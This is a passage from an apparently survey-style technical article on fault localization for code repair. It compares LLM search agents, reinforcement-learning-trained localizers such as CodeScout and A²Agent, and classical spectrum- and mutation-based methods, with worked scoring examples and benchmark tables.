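With the 9B model, mini-SWE-agent was far behind LocAgent at finding the right files. With the 35B model, it nearly caught up on files and ranked the right function first almost twice as often as LocAgent. This fits the idea that stronger models need less help, but size isn't the whole explanation, because mini-SWE-agent did better with the 4B model than with the 9B one. With the largest model, SemNav still beat mini-SWE-agent by more than ten points on both files and functions.

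These findings are easier to reconcile if "special tools" means two different things. Fattha and colleagues' tools mostly limit the output of searches and file reads that the model could perform without them. SemNav's language server supplies information that a text search can't, such as which `run` method a call reaches. But SemNav also differs from mini-SWE-agent in its starting list, its cards and its record of candidates, so the language server alone may not explain its lead.

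Neither study settles the question for the strongest models. Wei and colleagues' largest model has 35 billion parameters, and Fattha and colleagues varied the tools only with Haiku. Codex had the best F1 in their study using an ordinary shell, but it also had a larger model, which they didn't test with special tools.

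## Training models to localize

Researchers can also improve a search by training the model that carries it out. Training examples are plentiful because every merged fix records the files and functions that the developers changed. Scoring is also easy, because researchers only have to compare the localizer's answer with the gold locations, whereas training a model to write patches usually requires installing each project and running its tests. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on plain copies of repositories, without installing dependencies or running the projects' code.

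*SoRFT* (2025) turns each pull request into separate training exercises in finding files, functions and lines. In the function exercise, the model receives the issue and a list of the function names in a file, and must name the functions that the pull request modified. Training an agent to search is harder, because the gold patch shows where a search should end but not which tool calls lead there.

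### Imitation and trial and error

One method is to fine-tune a model on successful trajectories. A capable model attempts many issues, and researchers keep only the runs that reached the gold locations. They then train a smaller model to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls in those runs. The tool results stay in the smaller model's input, but the training loss excludes them so that the model isn't trained to predict file contents.

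The other solution is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same issue and receives a score, or reward, for each. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. This needs no example searches, but the model has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt scores zero, none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce.

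Many researchers therefore fine-tune a model before applying reinforcement learning. *Tool-integrated Reinforcement Learning for Repo Deep Search* (Ma, Peng et al., 2025) introduced ToolTrain, which does this for an agent named RepoSearcher. The agent has five tools for listing directories, finding a file's imports and fetching classes, functions or methods. ToolTrain fine-tunes the model on successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then applies reinforcement learning.

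In results that Sutawika and colleagues collected for Verified, the trained 32B model found 68.6% of the gold functions, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same tools (66.1%). A trained 7B model found 62.4%. However, only about a fifth of the files each of these models returned were correct, because RepoSearcher produces a fixed-length list.

*One Tool Is Enough* (2025) trains its agent, RepoNavigator, by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher model. The agent has a single tool, which jumps from a name in the code to its definition. But the training set includes only issues that the 7B model had solved at least once in 16 attempts before training, which removes the hardest ones.

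### Calculating a reward

CodeScout, the family of models that Sutawika and colleagues trained, uses this reward:

reward = F1 for files + F1 for classes + F1 for functions

Suppose a gold patch changes the methods `Form.clean` in `forms.py` and `Field.validate` in `fields.py`. The agent names `Form.clean` and `Form.save`, both in `forms.py`.

| Level | Predicted | Gold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
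|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `forms.py` | `forms.py`, `fields.py` | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Classes | `Form` | `Form`, `Field` | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Functions | `Form.clean`, `Form.save` | `Form.clean`, `Field.validate` | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The reward is 1.83 out of a possible 3. If three other attempts at the same issue earn 3, 0.67 and 0, the average of the four is 1.38. This attempt is 0.46 above the average (its advantage), so training makes all its actions slightly more likely. Partial credit is useful here because a reward for perfect answers only would treat this attempt as a failure, like the one that found nothing.

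### CodeScout: training with only a terminal

CodeScout searches with an ordinary Unix terminal and submits its answer through a second tool with fixed fields for the file, class and function. In early experiments the agent wrote its answer as text, and formatting mistakes made the reward unreliable.

The training tasks come from SWE-smith, which consists mostly of bugs that researchers inserted into working code. Sutawika and colleagues dropped tasks whose fix creates or deletes a file, and ignored non-Python files. This left 39,000 tasks from 128 repositories, none of which appear in the test benchmarks.

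They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3. The 4B version needed only 1,600 of the tasks, with eight attempts at each. The 14B version used 9,600 tasks, with four attempts at each. At first its rewards collapsed to nearly zero because it kept searching until it ran out of turns and never submitted an answer. Adding a bonus of 1 for finishing in exactly the fourth and last permitted turn solved this.

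The 1.7B model was too weak to train with reinforcement learning right away, because its file-level F1 on Verified was only 2.4%. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 4,000 runs in which CodeScout-14B had given a perfect answer, which raised its F1 to 46.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.5%.

The table shows F1 on Verified and on the 266 Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro. All the models used the terminal except RepoNavigator.

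| Model | Verified, files | Verified, functions | Pro, files | Pro, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScout-1.7B | 55.5% | 28.2% | 41.0% | 18.2% |
| CodeScout-4B | 68.5% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 29.0% |
| CodeScout-14B | 68.6% | 40.3% | 53.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 49.7% | 13.3% | 37.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 43.1% | 16.1% | 30.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 62.9% | 24.0% | 46.9% | 12.3% |
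| RepoNavigator-32B | 67.8% | 34.1% | 57.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.2% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 42.3% |

CodeScout-4B beat a model eight times its size that had not been trained to localize on every measure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were still well ahead, especially at locating functions. But they needed a reminder to submit their answer before the last of six turns. Without it, they usually kept searching until they ran out of turns, and Claude's file-level F1 on Verified was 0.8%.

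These results also bear on whether special tools help strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's function-level F1 on Verified was 61.8% with the terminal and 43.6% with RepoNavigator's jump tool. The gap is large, although the two figures come from different research teams.

CodeScout's use of the terminal became simpler during training. After about 200 training steps, the 14B model relied almost entirely on two commands, `rg` to search for text and `sed` to read a range of lines. On the task django-13363, it searched for the name `TruncDate`, read the first 500 lines of the file that defines it, and named exactly the right file, classes and functions.

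Sutawika and colleagues also trained the 4B model with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Function-level F1 on Pro ranged only from 22.0% to 25.1%, so they conclude that the reward and the tools probably matter more than the algorithm. The details of an algorithm can still matter. Changing how one of the four averaged the loss over long attempts cut file-level F1 from 54.8% to 42.0%.

### Giving credit to single actions

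CodeScout gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If the final answer is right, training reinforces the useless searches along with the useful ones. CodeScout also treats an agent that opened the gold file but named another one like an agent that never opened it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *A²AGENT* that this kind of near miss made up over 40% of failures in each system they compared with their own.

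Their system, A²Agent, adds two rewards to CodeScout's:

- At each turn, the agent earns the share of the gold files, classes and functions that it has just seen for the first time.
- At the end, it earns up to 1 for the share of the gold locations it saw that it also named. An agent that saw the gold function but named another function in the same class would earn 0.67, because it got the file and class right.

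The value of an action is its own reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by 0.9 for every turn of delay. For example, two attempts at an issue with one gold function might begin with the same fruitless search. In attempt A, the agent opens an irrelevant file on turn 2, opens the gold function on turn 3 and names it on turn 4. In attempt B, it opens the gold function on turn 2 and names it on turn 3. CodeScout's reward is 3 for both attempts.

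A²Agent gives a reward of 3 for opening the function and 4 for naming it. The turn 2 action is therefore worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 in attempt B, but only 0.9 × 6.6 = 5.9 in attempt A. Both actions followed the same search, so A²Agent compares them directly, reinforcing the one in B and discouraging the one in A.

A full training run uses eight attempts per issue, and A²Agent compares turns that have the same last action or last two actions. When enough turns match, these comparisons determine five-sixths of an action's credit, and the result of the whole attempt determines the rest. The matching is approximate because two agents that took the same last two actions may have read different code earlier.

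Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,410 runs by a 30B teacher before applying these rewards. They used 2,438 training tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of real GitHub issues. The table shows F1 on Verified for an 8B model trained in different ways.

| Training | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 66.2% | 35.4% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, same credit for every action | 67.5% | 34.3% |
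| A²Agent without action matching or the reward for naming | 71.0% | 38.7% |
| Full A²Agent | 73.3% | 41.0% |

Rewarding discoveries turn by turn seems to have helped most. The other two components added 2.3 points each for files and functions, but each version was run only once, so differences of this size are uncertain.

A task from Sphinx, which generates documentation from code, shows the difference between fine-tuning alone and the full A²Agent method. The issue was about a return type that should not have appeared. The model trained only with fine-tuning searched file summaries for "autodoc typehints", found nothing, and went to a neighbouring file instead. The full A²Agent's first results were also unhelpful, but it then searched the code itself for the setting `autodoc_typehints` and found the function that reads it.

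The 8B A²Agent had a higher file-level F1 than CodeScout-14B on Verified (73.3% against 68.6%) and Pro (60.1% against 53.6%). At the function level, it led by one or two points. The paper's headline gains of 1.58% and 8.55% are relative, equal to 0.8 and 3.4 points of F1 averaged over files, classes and functions. A²Agent has six tools, including a code graph and a search of past commits, so better training may not explain the whole difference.

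### A small model that searches for a larger one

A small model trained to localize can work as a subagent that searches the repository and gives a list of locations to a larger model, which writes the patch. This keeps failed searches out of the larger model's context, and the small model can search quickly and cheaply.

Cognition, which makes the coding agents Devin and Windsurf, built its product Fast Context this way. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes the product's two models, which can make up to eight tool calls at once and must answer by the fourth turn. They return files and line ranges instead of a summary, because a weak model's summary could mislead a stronger model and is hard to score.

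The reward is a version of F1 that favours precision:

weighted F1 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 give 0.83, while swapping the two values gives 0.56. Ordinary F1 is 0.67 in both cases. Cognition chose this weighting because it found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code, which the agent could usually find with a few more searches. The *CONTEXTBENCH* results suggest otherwise, since the resolve rate there followed file recall much more closely than precision.

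Cognition claims, based on its own tests on an internal dataset, that its models match or beat the leading models of the time at retrieval and are about ten times faster. Some of the speed comes from fast hardware. On a sample of difficult Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed as many tasks with the subagent as without it, and took less time.

Existing small models may be adequate without special training. Al Awad and Ivanov compared four of them with GLM-4.7-Flash, the best of the five models they studied. The table shows how much of GLM-4.7-Flash's Hit@3 each model kept and how much it saved. The first figure in each cell is for Verified and the second is for the other repositories.

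| Model | Hit@3 kept | Fewer tokens | Lower estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 94%, 89% | 88%, 84% | 34%, 9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 89%, 90% | 95%, 93% | 81%, 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87%, 88% | 89%, 85% | 88%, 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83%, 78% | 94%, 92% | 92%, 90% |

Most of the savings came from shorter searches. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 27 steps per Verified task, while the others averaged between three and eight. Using fewer tokens didn't always lower the price much, because Qwen3-Coder's tokens cost more. GLM-4.7-Flash is a lightweight model, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy a small model would lose compared with a frontier model.

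Al Awad and Ivanov suggest starting with a cheap model and calling a stronger one if the first returns nothing, or if the repair model reports that the returned files don't contain the behaviour in the issue. They did not test this approach or measure repair.

Sutawika and colleagues measured repair on SWE-bench Verified. When the prompt included CodeScout-14B's locations, Qwen3-4B's resolve rate rose from 13.4% to 17.2%, and it used 17% fewer input tokens. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved only four more tasks, going from 45.2% to 46.0%. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect when they passed locations to Agentless's repair stage. It resolved 38.1% of tasks with A²Agent's locations and 31.8% with LocAgent's, though both localizers used the same 4B base model. A likely reason for the larger effect is that Agentless's repair stage can't search for code the localizer missed, whereas the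 agents in the CodeScout test could.

### What the models learn

Training can raise a model's F1 without helping it find more of the right files. On Verified, the share of gold files that Qwen3-14B found (recall) fell slightly, from 71.2% to 68.7%, while the share of the files it named that were correct (precision) rose from 36.5% to 71.0%. Pro and Lite show the same pattern. For files, the 14B model mainly learned to leave out wrong answers. It did learn to find more functions, with recall rising from 23.6% to 40.3%, and the 4B model improved its recall of both files and functions.

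The reward also discourages some useful answers, because the model gets no credit for naming a place where a different fix would work. Training may therefore teach it where the developers tend to put fixes as well as how to diagnose a fault. That can be worth learning, since a maintainer may prefer a fix in the usual place. The artificial bugs in SWE-smith have a clearer correct location, but they may resemble real faults less closely.

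Support locations cause a similar problem, because they help with repair but count as wrong answers. Naming one such file alongside a single gold file cuts the file-level F1 from 1 to 0.67. Even Fang and colleagues' system, NINJA, learns from a reward based only on edited locations. Sutawika and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that it is hard to label all the relevant code for thousands of training tasks.

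A model can also earn the reward from memory. If it remembers where Django's template filters are, it can name the file without searching and score as well as a model that found it by searching. A²Agent's rewards for discoveries reduce the incentive to do this, because the agent earns them only for locations it reaches with its tools. Neither paper measures how much its trained models rely on memory.

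There is fairly good evidence that the training transfers to new repositories. Both Sutawika et al. and Kim et al. kept the test repositories out of their training data. CodeScout-4B gained 23.5 points of function-level F1 over its untrained version on SWE-bench Verified and 20.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, so most of the improvement carried over to a harder set of projects. However, Qwen3, which both teams started from, may have already seen these public projects and perhaps memorized benchmark tasks, and neither team tested private code.

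There is little evidence about programming languages other than Python. CodeScout's terminal works with any language, but Sutawika and colleagues trained and tested it almost entirely on Python, because large training sets in other languages were scarce and extracting gold functions requires separate software for each language. Kim and colleagues also used Python benchmarks. The ranker *SweRank+* has been tested on ten languages, but learning to rank functions is different from learning to search step by step.

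There is even less evidence about feature requests, for which neither CodeScout nor A²Agent reports separate results. CodeScout's training excludes every fix that creates a file, so the model isn't trained to decide where a new file belongs. It can get credit for some additions to existing files, where the right answer is the class that should contain a new method or the file that should contain a new standalone function. But these cases are probably rare in a training set made mostly of inserted bugs.

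## Spectrum-based and mutation-based localization, and how agents compare

The retrievers, workflows and agents described so far find a fault mainly by reading the issue and the code. Classical fault localization instead runs the program's tests and does not use the bug report. Its two main families are spectrum-based methods, which compare the code that runs in failing and passing tests, and mutation-based methods, which change the code and check whether the test results change.

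### Scoring lines by coverage

A spectrum-based method works in three steps:

1. It runs all the tests and records which lines each one executes. These records are the program's spectrum, more often called its coverage.
2. For each line, it counts the failing tests and the passing tests that executed it.
3. It turns the two counts into a suspiciousness score and sorts the lines by score.

A faulty line has to run to cause a failure, so the most suspicious lines are those that run in many failing tests and few passing ones. Researchers have proposed many formulas for the score, and Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compared five of them. Two of the best known are Tarantula and Ochiai:

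Tarantula score = (f / F) / (f / F + p / P)

Ochiai score = f / √(F × (f + p))

- f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that executed the line.
- F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests.

Suppose a program has one failing test and three passing tests.

| Tests that execute the line | f | p | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failing test only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
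| The failing test and one passing test | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The failing test and all three passing tests | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two passing tests only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas rank the lines in the same order. They always do when only one test fails, because the lines that test executes can differ only in how many passing tests execute them.

With more than one failing test, the formulas can disagree. Suppose there are two failing tests and three passing ones. Line X runs in one failing test and no passing tests, while line Y runs in both failing tests and one passing test. Tarantula scores X at 1 and Y at 0.75, but Ochiai scores X at 0.71 and Y at 0.82. Tarantula gives X the maximum score because no passing test runs it, whereas Ochiai gives X a lower score because it doesn't run in the other failing test. An agent that writes one reproduction test usually has only one failing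 test, so it makes no difference which of the two formulas it uses.

### Ties and coincidental correctness

Lines that always run together get the same score, so coverage can't separate them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMLOC*, give the example of a faulty softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It should subtract the largest input from every input before taking exponentials, but line 5 adds it instead. There are four tests:

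| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Pass |
| −1, 0, 1 | Pass |
| 1000, 1001 | Fail |
| 10000, 10001 | Fail |

All four tests execute the same six lines, so each line has an Ochiai score of 2 / √(2 × 4), or 0.71. Pearson and colleagues rank every tied line at the average position, which is 3.5 here, while Yang and colleagues use the worst position, which is 6.

The first two tests pass even though they run the faulty line. Adding the same number to every input doesn't change a softmax, so the fault has no visible effect until the inputs are large enough to overflow. This is called coincidental correctness, and every such test lowers the faulty line's score.

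The faulty line in django-15863 would have the same problem, because it runs whenever `floatformat` converts a value. A test that formats 7.7 runs the line and passes. The fallback after it, which loses the digits, runs less often because ordinary floats are converted without it. Suppose 15 passing tests run the faulty line and 8 of them also run the fallback. With one failing test, the faulty line's Ochiai score is 1 / √16, or 0.25, and the fallback's is 1 / √9, or 0.33. The fallback therefore ranks above the line that the developers changed.

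### Changing the code and rerunning the tests

A mutation-based method can distinguish between lines that always run together. It makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign, and runs the tests on each. A line is probably at fault if changing it makes a failing test pass, and probably correct if changing it makes passing tests fail.

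MUSE and Metallaxis are two well-known methods of this kind. MUSE scores each mutant as follows:

MUSE score = a − w × b

- a is the number of failing tests that pass on the mutant.
- b is the number of passing tests that fail on the mutant.
- w is the sum of a over all the program's mutants divided by the sum of b. It stops b from dominating the score, because random changes break tests far more often than they repair them.

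A line's MUSE score is the average over its mutants.

Metallaxis uses the Ochiai formula, but f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests whose outcome changes on the mutant. Any change counts, even if a failing test still fails but with a different error message. A line's score is that of its highest-scoring mutant.

To see how the two differ, suppose a tool makes only three mutants of the softmax function. Line 5 of the original function adds the largest input m to each input x, and line 8 divides each exponential e by the sum s of all the exponentials.

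| Mutant | Failing tests | Passing tests | MUSE | Metallaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 5: x − m | Both pass | Both still pass | 2 | 1 |
| Line 5: x × m | Both fail as before | Both still pass | 0 | 0 |
| Line 8: e × s | Both fail with a different output | Both fail | −2 | 0.71 |

Under MUSE, line 5 scores 1, the average of 2 and 0, and line 8 scores −2. Under Metallaxis, line 5 scores 1 and line 8 scores 0.71. Both methods rank line 5 higher, although coverage couldn't distinguish the two. The second mutant halves line 5's MUSE score but doesn't change its Metallaxis score.

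This extra information takes a lot of computation to collect. A spectrum-based method runs the test suite once, while a mutation-based method runs it once per mutant. With 500 mutants and a two-minute test suite, that takes almost 17 hours. Pearson and colleagues used over 100,000 CPU-hours to run mutation-based methods on 3,390 faults, or about 30 CPU-hours per fault, even after optimizations that cut running time more than tenfold.

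### Artificial and real faults

Pearson and colleagues compared the methods on 310 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes it. They also compared the methods on 2,995 artificial bugs, which they made by mutating the lines that the real fixes had changed. Most earlier comparisons had used artificial bugs.

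Their measure, the EXAM score, is the faulty statement's position in the ranking divided by the number of statements in the program. An EXAM score of 0.04 means the faulty statement ranks 400th in a program of 10,000 statements. The table shows average scores, and lower is better. DStar is another coverage formula.

| Method | Artificial bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
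| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| MUSE | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Metallaxis did best on the artificial bugs, but on the real ones it did worse than all five coverage formulas. One reason is that a second mutation can often undo an artificial bug exactly. If the bug is a plus sign changed to a minus sign, the tool will try changing it back, every failing test will pass, and the line will get a very high score. Almost none of the real bugs could be undone this way. For example, the repair of django-15863 replaces `repr` with `str`, which a tool that swaps operators and alters constants would be unlikely to try. In addition, about 10% of the real bugs involve a statement that the tool can't mutate, and such statements go to the bottom of the ranking.

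The averages somewhat understate Metallaxis's performance. It ranked the faulty statement higher than Ochiai did for 168 of the 310 real bugs and lower for 124, but its failures were much worse. A programmer with plenty of computing time might still prefer it.

The choice of coverage formula hardly mattered. Ochiai and Tarantula did equally well on 232 of the real bugs. Pearson and colleagues also retested ten earlier findings comparing methods. On the real bugs, four were reversed and the other six were not statistically significant. They conclude that results on artificial bugs do not predict which method works best on real ones. This may also matter for systems such as CodeScout that train mostly on inserted bugs.

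In all these scores, a bug counts as found when the first faulty statement appears in the ranking, but 76% of real fixes span several statements. When the ranking had to include every faulty statement, the best method's average EXAM score worsened from 0.040 to 0.191. Strict Acc@k is harder than Hit@k in the same way.

About 30% of fixes only add new code, which leaves no faulty statement to rank. For these bugs, Pearson and colleagues identified by hand every place the new code could go and counted any of them as correct, which is more lenient than scoring against the gold patch.

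### Whether rankings help programmers

A good ranking is useful only if its reader can recognize the fault. Parnin and Orso (2011) tested this with graduate students in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* In the main experiment, 24 students each debugged two Java programs, a Tetris game and an XML parser called NanoXML. Each student had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for one program and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

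The list made no significant difference overall. Students with the list averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris, compared with 14 minutes 14 seconds for those without it. The benefit was clearest among the ten students who solved both tasks. Those with the list finished Tetris in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average, compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds for those without it. The list didn't help significantly on NanoXML, the harder task.

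Parnin and Orso then gave ten other students the list for both programs. For half of the students, the researchers moved the faulty Tetris statement down from position 7 to 35 and the faulty NanoXML statement up from 83 to 16. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the improved NanoXML ranking were slower. With five students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

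The position may have mattered so little because the students jumped to statements that fitted their own ideas about the bug instead of working down the list in order. Four of the students with the worse Tetris ranking found a different, higher-ranked statement in the faulty function and started from there. Finding the faulty statement wasn't enough either, since only one of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on it stopped using the list at that point. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

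The list may have improved the repairs, though. Several students without it stopped the Tetris failure by changing the code that rotates the pieces, which left the actual fault in place. None of the students with the list did this.

The study covered only two bugs, and students may not be typical of professional programmers. But the results are consistent with later findings that agents often open the gold file and then name a different one. The students also asked to see the values of variables and to know why each statement was on the list. A coverage score explains very little of this, while a language model can attach a diagnosis to each location, as SHERLOC does.

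### Why issue benchmarks don't suit the classical methods

Defects4J provides the failing test that classical methods need, but SWE-bench withholds it. Martinez and Franch consider the SWE-bench setting closer to real development, where a bug report usually comes without a test.

The tests in Defects4J are also better than a developer could expect at that stage, because they come from the commit that fixed the bug or a later one, when the people writing them already knew what was wrong. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that repair tools produced fewer correct patches, and took longer, with users' tests than with developers' tests.

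An agent can work from the issue text alone, and it can handle a feature request, which has no failing behaviour to trace. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) notes that agents usually localize implicitly instead of ranking suspicious statements.

The results of the classical methods don't depend on how well the reporter described the bug. If existing code caused a failure, the failing test must have run it, so a spectrum-based method can rule out everything the test didn't run. An agent that only reads code can't rule out code with nearly as much certainty. Coverage also takes little compute to collect and gives the same ranking every time, unless the tests are unreliable.

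None of these studies ran MUSE or Metallaxis on SWE-bench, so there are no mutation-based results to compare with the agents' scores. Researchers could run these methods with the hidden fail-to-pass tests, but the methods would then use evidence that the agents lack. The 500 Verified tasks would also take about 15,000 CPU-hours at the average of 30 CPU-hours per fault in Pearson and colleagues' experiments, although those experiments used different projects and test suites.

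### Language models with a failing test

The comparison is fairer when the language model also gets a failing test. Several systems do this on Defects4J. AutoFL shows the model the signatures of classes and methods related to the failure and lets it choose which ones to read in full. It repeats the process several times and takes a majority vote.

*A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM4FL, which starts with all the methods that the failing tests execute. This list can be too long for one prompt, so LLM4FL orders the methods with a spectrum-based formula and splits them into groups. One agent uses the failing test and stack trace to pick out suspicious methods in each group. A second follows function calls from those methods and ranks what it finds. A third critiques the rankings and merges them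 into one list.

Rafi and colleagues report that LLM4FL's top-1 accuracy on 675 real bugs from 14 Java projects was 18.55% higher than AutoFL's and 4.82% higher than that of SoapFL, which also uses several agents. LLM4FL cost $0.05 per bug, the lowest of the three. It also beat DeepFL and Grace, two older systems that learn from past bugs. These results show that language models can use coverage well, but they don't show how well the same systems would do with only a bug report.

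### The order of the suspects

The order of a list of suspect methods may influence how a model ranks them. Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Order Matters!*. They gave GPT-4o mini a failing test, its stack trace and the methods the test had executed, and asked for the ten most suspicious methods. They then repeated the request with the same methods in different orders. The table shows how often the model ranked a faulty method first across 501 Defects4J bugs.

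| Order of the methods in the prompt | Faulty method ranked first |
|---|---|
| Faulty methods first | 57.4% |
| Ranked by DepGraph, a trained neural network | 48.3% |
| Closest to the test in the call graph first | 34.9% |
| Ranked by Ochiai | 32.7% |
| Longest methods first | 32.5% |
| Random | About 21% |
| Faulty methods last | 19.4% |

The model was about three times as likely to name the faulty method when that method came first as when it came last. On 207 bugs from BugsInPy, a similar collection of real Python bugs, accuracy fell from about 33% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern.

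Prompt length doesn't fully explain why the order of the methods affects accuracy. In the shortest quarter of the Defects4J prompts, which listed six methods on average, accuracy still fell from 79% to 44%. Memorization doesn't explain the effect either. With the methods renamed and the list split into groups of 50, the gap between the best and worst orders was about 20 points, almost the same as with the original names.

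Smaller groups nearly removed the order bias when the model ranked one group at a time and carried its ranking forward to the next. With groups of 50, accuracy was 55.5% in the best order and 33.9% in the worst. With groups of ten, it was 43.3% and 42.1%. But the average of the two orders fell slightly, from 44.7% to 42.7%, and smaller groups require more calls to the model.

The same experiment compares Ochiai, a classical technique, with a language model on 501 bugs. Ochiai alone ranked a faulty method first for 101 bugs (20.2%), while the model found 164 when it received the methods in Ochiai's order. Rafi and colleagues take this to mean that a model can considerably improve a simple statistical ranking. However, the model did equally well when the longest methods came first, an order that requires no coverage scores. Ochiai's order was better than a random one, but there is little sign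 that the model benefited from anything specific to Ochiai.

The model, a small one from 2024, also made the best ranking worse. DepGraph alone ranked a faulty method first for 299 bugs (59.7%), but only 242 remained first after the model reranked its list. DepGraph needs past bugs to learn from, which many projects don't have.

The bias towards early entries may matter less for an agent that chooses what to read, because such an agent isn't given a fixed list. It matters more for rerankers such as those in BLAgent and SweRank, which receive candidates from a search. The bias can even help if the search tends to put the right file near the top, but it makes the search's mistakes harder to correct. Both models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may be less sensitive to order.

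### Turning a model's reasoning into checks

SemLoc, presented by Yang and colleagues in *SEMLOC*, tackles a smaller problem, ranking the lines inside one suspicious function, given the function and its tests. A language model writes properties that should hold at particular points in the function, and SemLoc inserts them as runtime checks. It then runs the tests and gives each check an Ochiai score based on which tests violate the check, rather than which tests execute a line.

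In the softmax example, one check requires that no value be positive after line 5. All four tests violate it, so its score is 0.71. Another check requires every result to lie between 0 and 1. Only the two failing tests violate it, so its score is 1, but it describes a symptom at the end of the function. To find the cause, SemLoc has the model rewrite a suspected line and then reruns the tests. A patch at the end of the function doesn't help, but changing the plus sign in line 5 to a minus sign makes all four tests pass. This is close to mutation-based localization, except that the model proposes one likely change, where a mutation tool would try many mechanical ones.

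Yang and colleagues tested SemLoc on 809 real Python bugs. The last column covers the 185 bugs where the faulty line is tied with at least half of the lines the tests cover. The figures for language models are averages over four models, including GPT-5.5.

| Method | Acc@1 | Acc@5 | Acc@1 with large ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 12.5% | 58.7% | 2.2% |
| Ochiai | 15.7% | 62.7% | 2.2% |
| Model with the function only | 50.0% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
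| Model with the function and the tests | 82.0% | 96.0% | 87.2% |
| SemLoc | 81.4% | 93.4% | 86.3% |

The coverage formulas did badly at ranking the faulty line first, partly because of which bugs were chosen. Yang and colleagues kept only bugs in which the fault lies inside an expression and the fix leaves the function's structure unchanged, where coverage helps least. They also dropped bugs where a failing test crashes on the faulty line. Tied lines all get the worst position in the tie, so a large tie almost guarantees a miss. Even so, Ochiai ranked the faulty line in its top five more often than a model that saw only the function did.

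Providing the tests and their error messages raised the models' Acc@1 by 32 points. Failing tests are evidently as valuable to a language model as to a classical method, even when the model never runs them. However, these tests were unusually informative because a coding agent had written 15 to 20 of them for each function after seeing the correct version. An agent working on an issue has no comparable tests.

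SemLoc's checks help identify which of its answers to trust, though they didn't make it more accurate than asking the model one question. For 68.4% of its top-ranked lines, SemLoc had a patch that passed all the tests, and 93.6% of those lines were correct. When the models were used to rate their own answers, they reported at least 90% confidence in 76.2% of them, but only 84.1% of those were correct.

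### Adding coverage to an agent's search

Hybrid systems combine an agent's search with evidence from running tests. If a failing test is available, AutoCodeRover can prioritize methods with high coverage scores. CodeR and PatchPilot are also hybrids.

On an issue benchmark, a hybrid first has to obtain that failing test. It could then work as follows:

1. The agent writes a reproduction test from the issue and confirms that it fails.
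2. The software runs this test and the repository's existing tests, and records which code each one executes.
3. It scores every function with a formula such as Ochiai.
4. The agent receives the highest-scoring functions as suggestions, and continues to search with its usual tools.

If a researcher uses the hidden fail-to-pass tests in the first step instead, the hybrid has an advantage over ordinary agents, so their resolve rates are not comparable.

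Coverage can be most useful when the wording of an issue is misleading. In the SymPy task that BLAgent missed, the issue was about the function `ceiling`, but the fix was in `core/mul.py`. A test that reproduces the wrong result has to run the faulty multiplication code. However, many of SymPy's passing tests probably run that code too, which would give it a low Ochiai score. For faults in widely used code, it may be better to use coverage only to rule out code the failing test never ran, and let the model rank the rest.

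A language model can distinguish between lines that have the same coverage-based score. All six softmax lines are tied, but a model that has learned how softmax works can identify the wrong sign.

### When the reproduction test is wrong

The quality of the failing test limits how well a hybrid can work, and language models often write bad tests. For example, more than half of Agentless's reproduction tests failed even with the developers' fix applied.

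A wrong test can still produce the right coverage. If the agent calls `floatformat` with a long number but expects the wrong digits, the test still runs the faulty conversion. The spectrum and the ranking are then the same as for a correct test. The mistake causes trouble later, when the test rejects a correct patch.

A test that fails before it reaches the fault distorts the ranking more. Suppose the agent's script renders a template but forgets to configure Django's settings. Django raises an error before `floatformat` runs, so the script fails and seems to confirm the bug. Because no failing test has executed the faulty line, its Ochiai score is 0, and the code that ran before the error is ranked most suspicious. An agent can often catch this by comparing the error message with the symptom in the issue.

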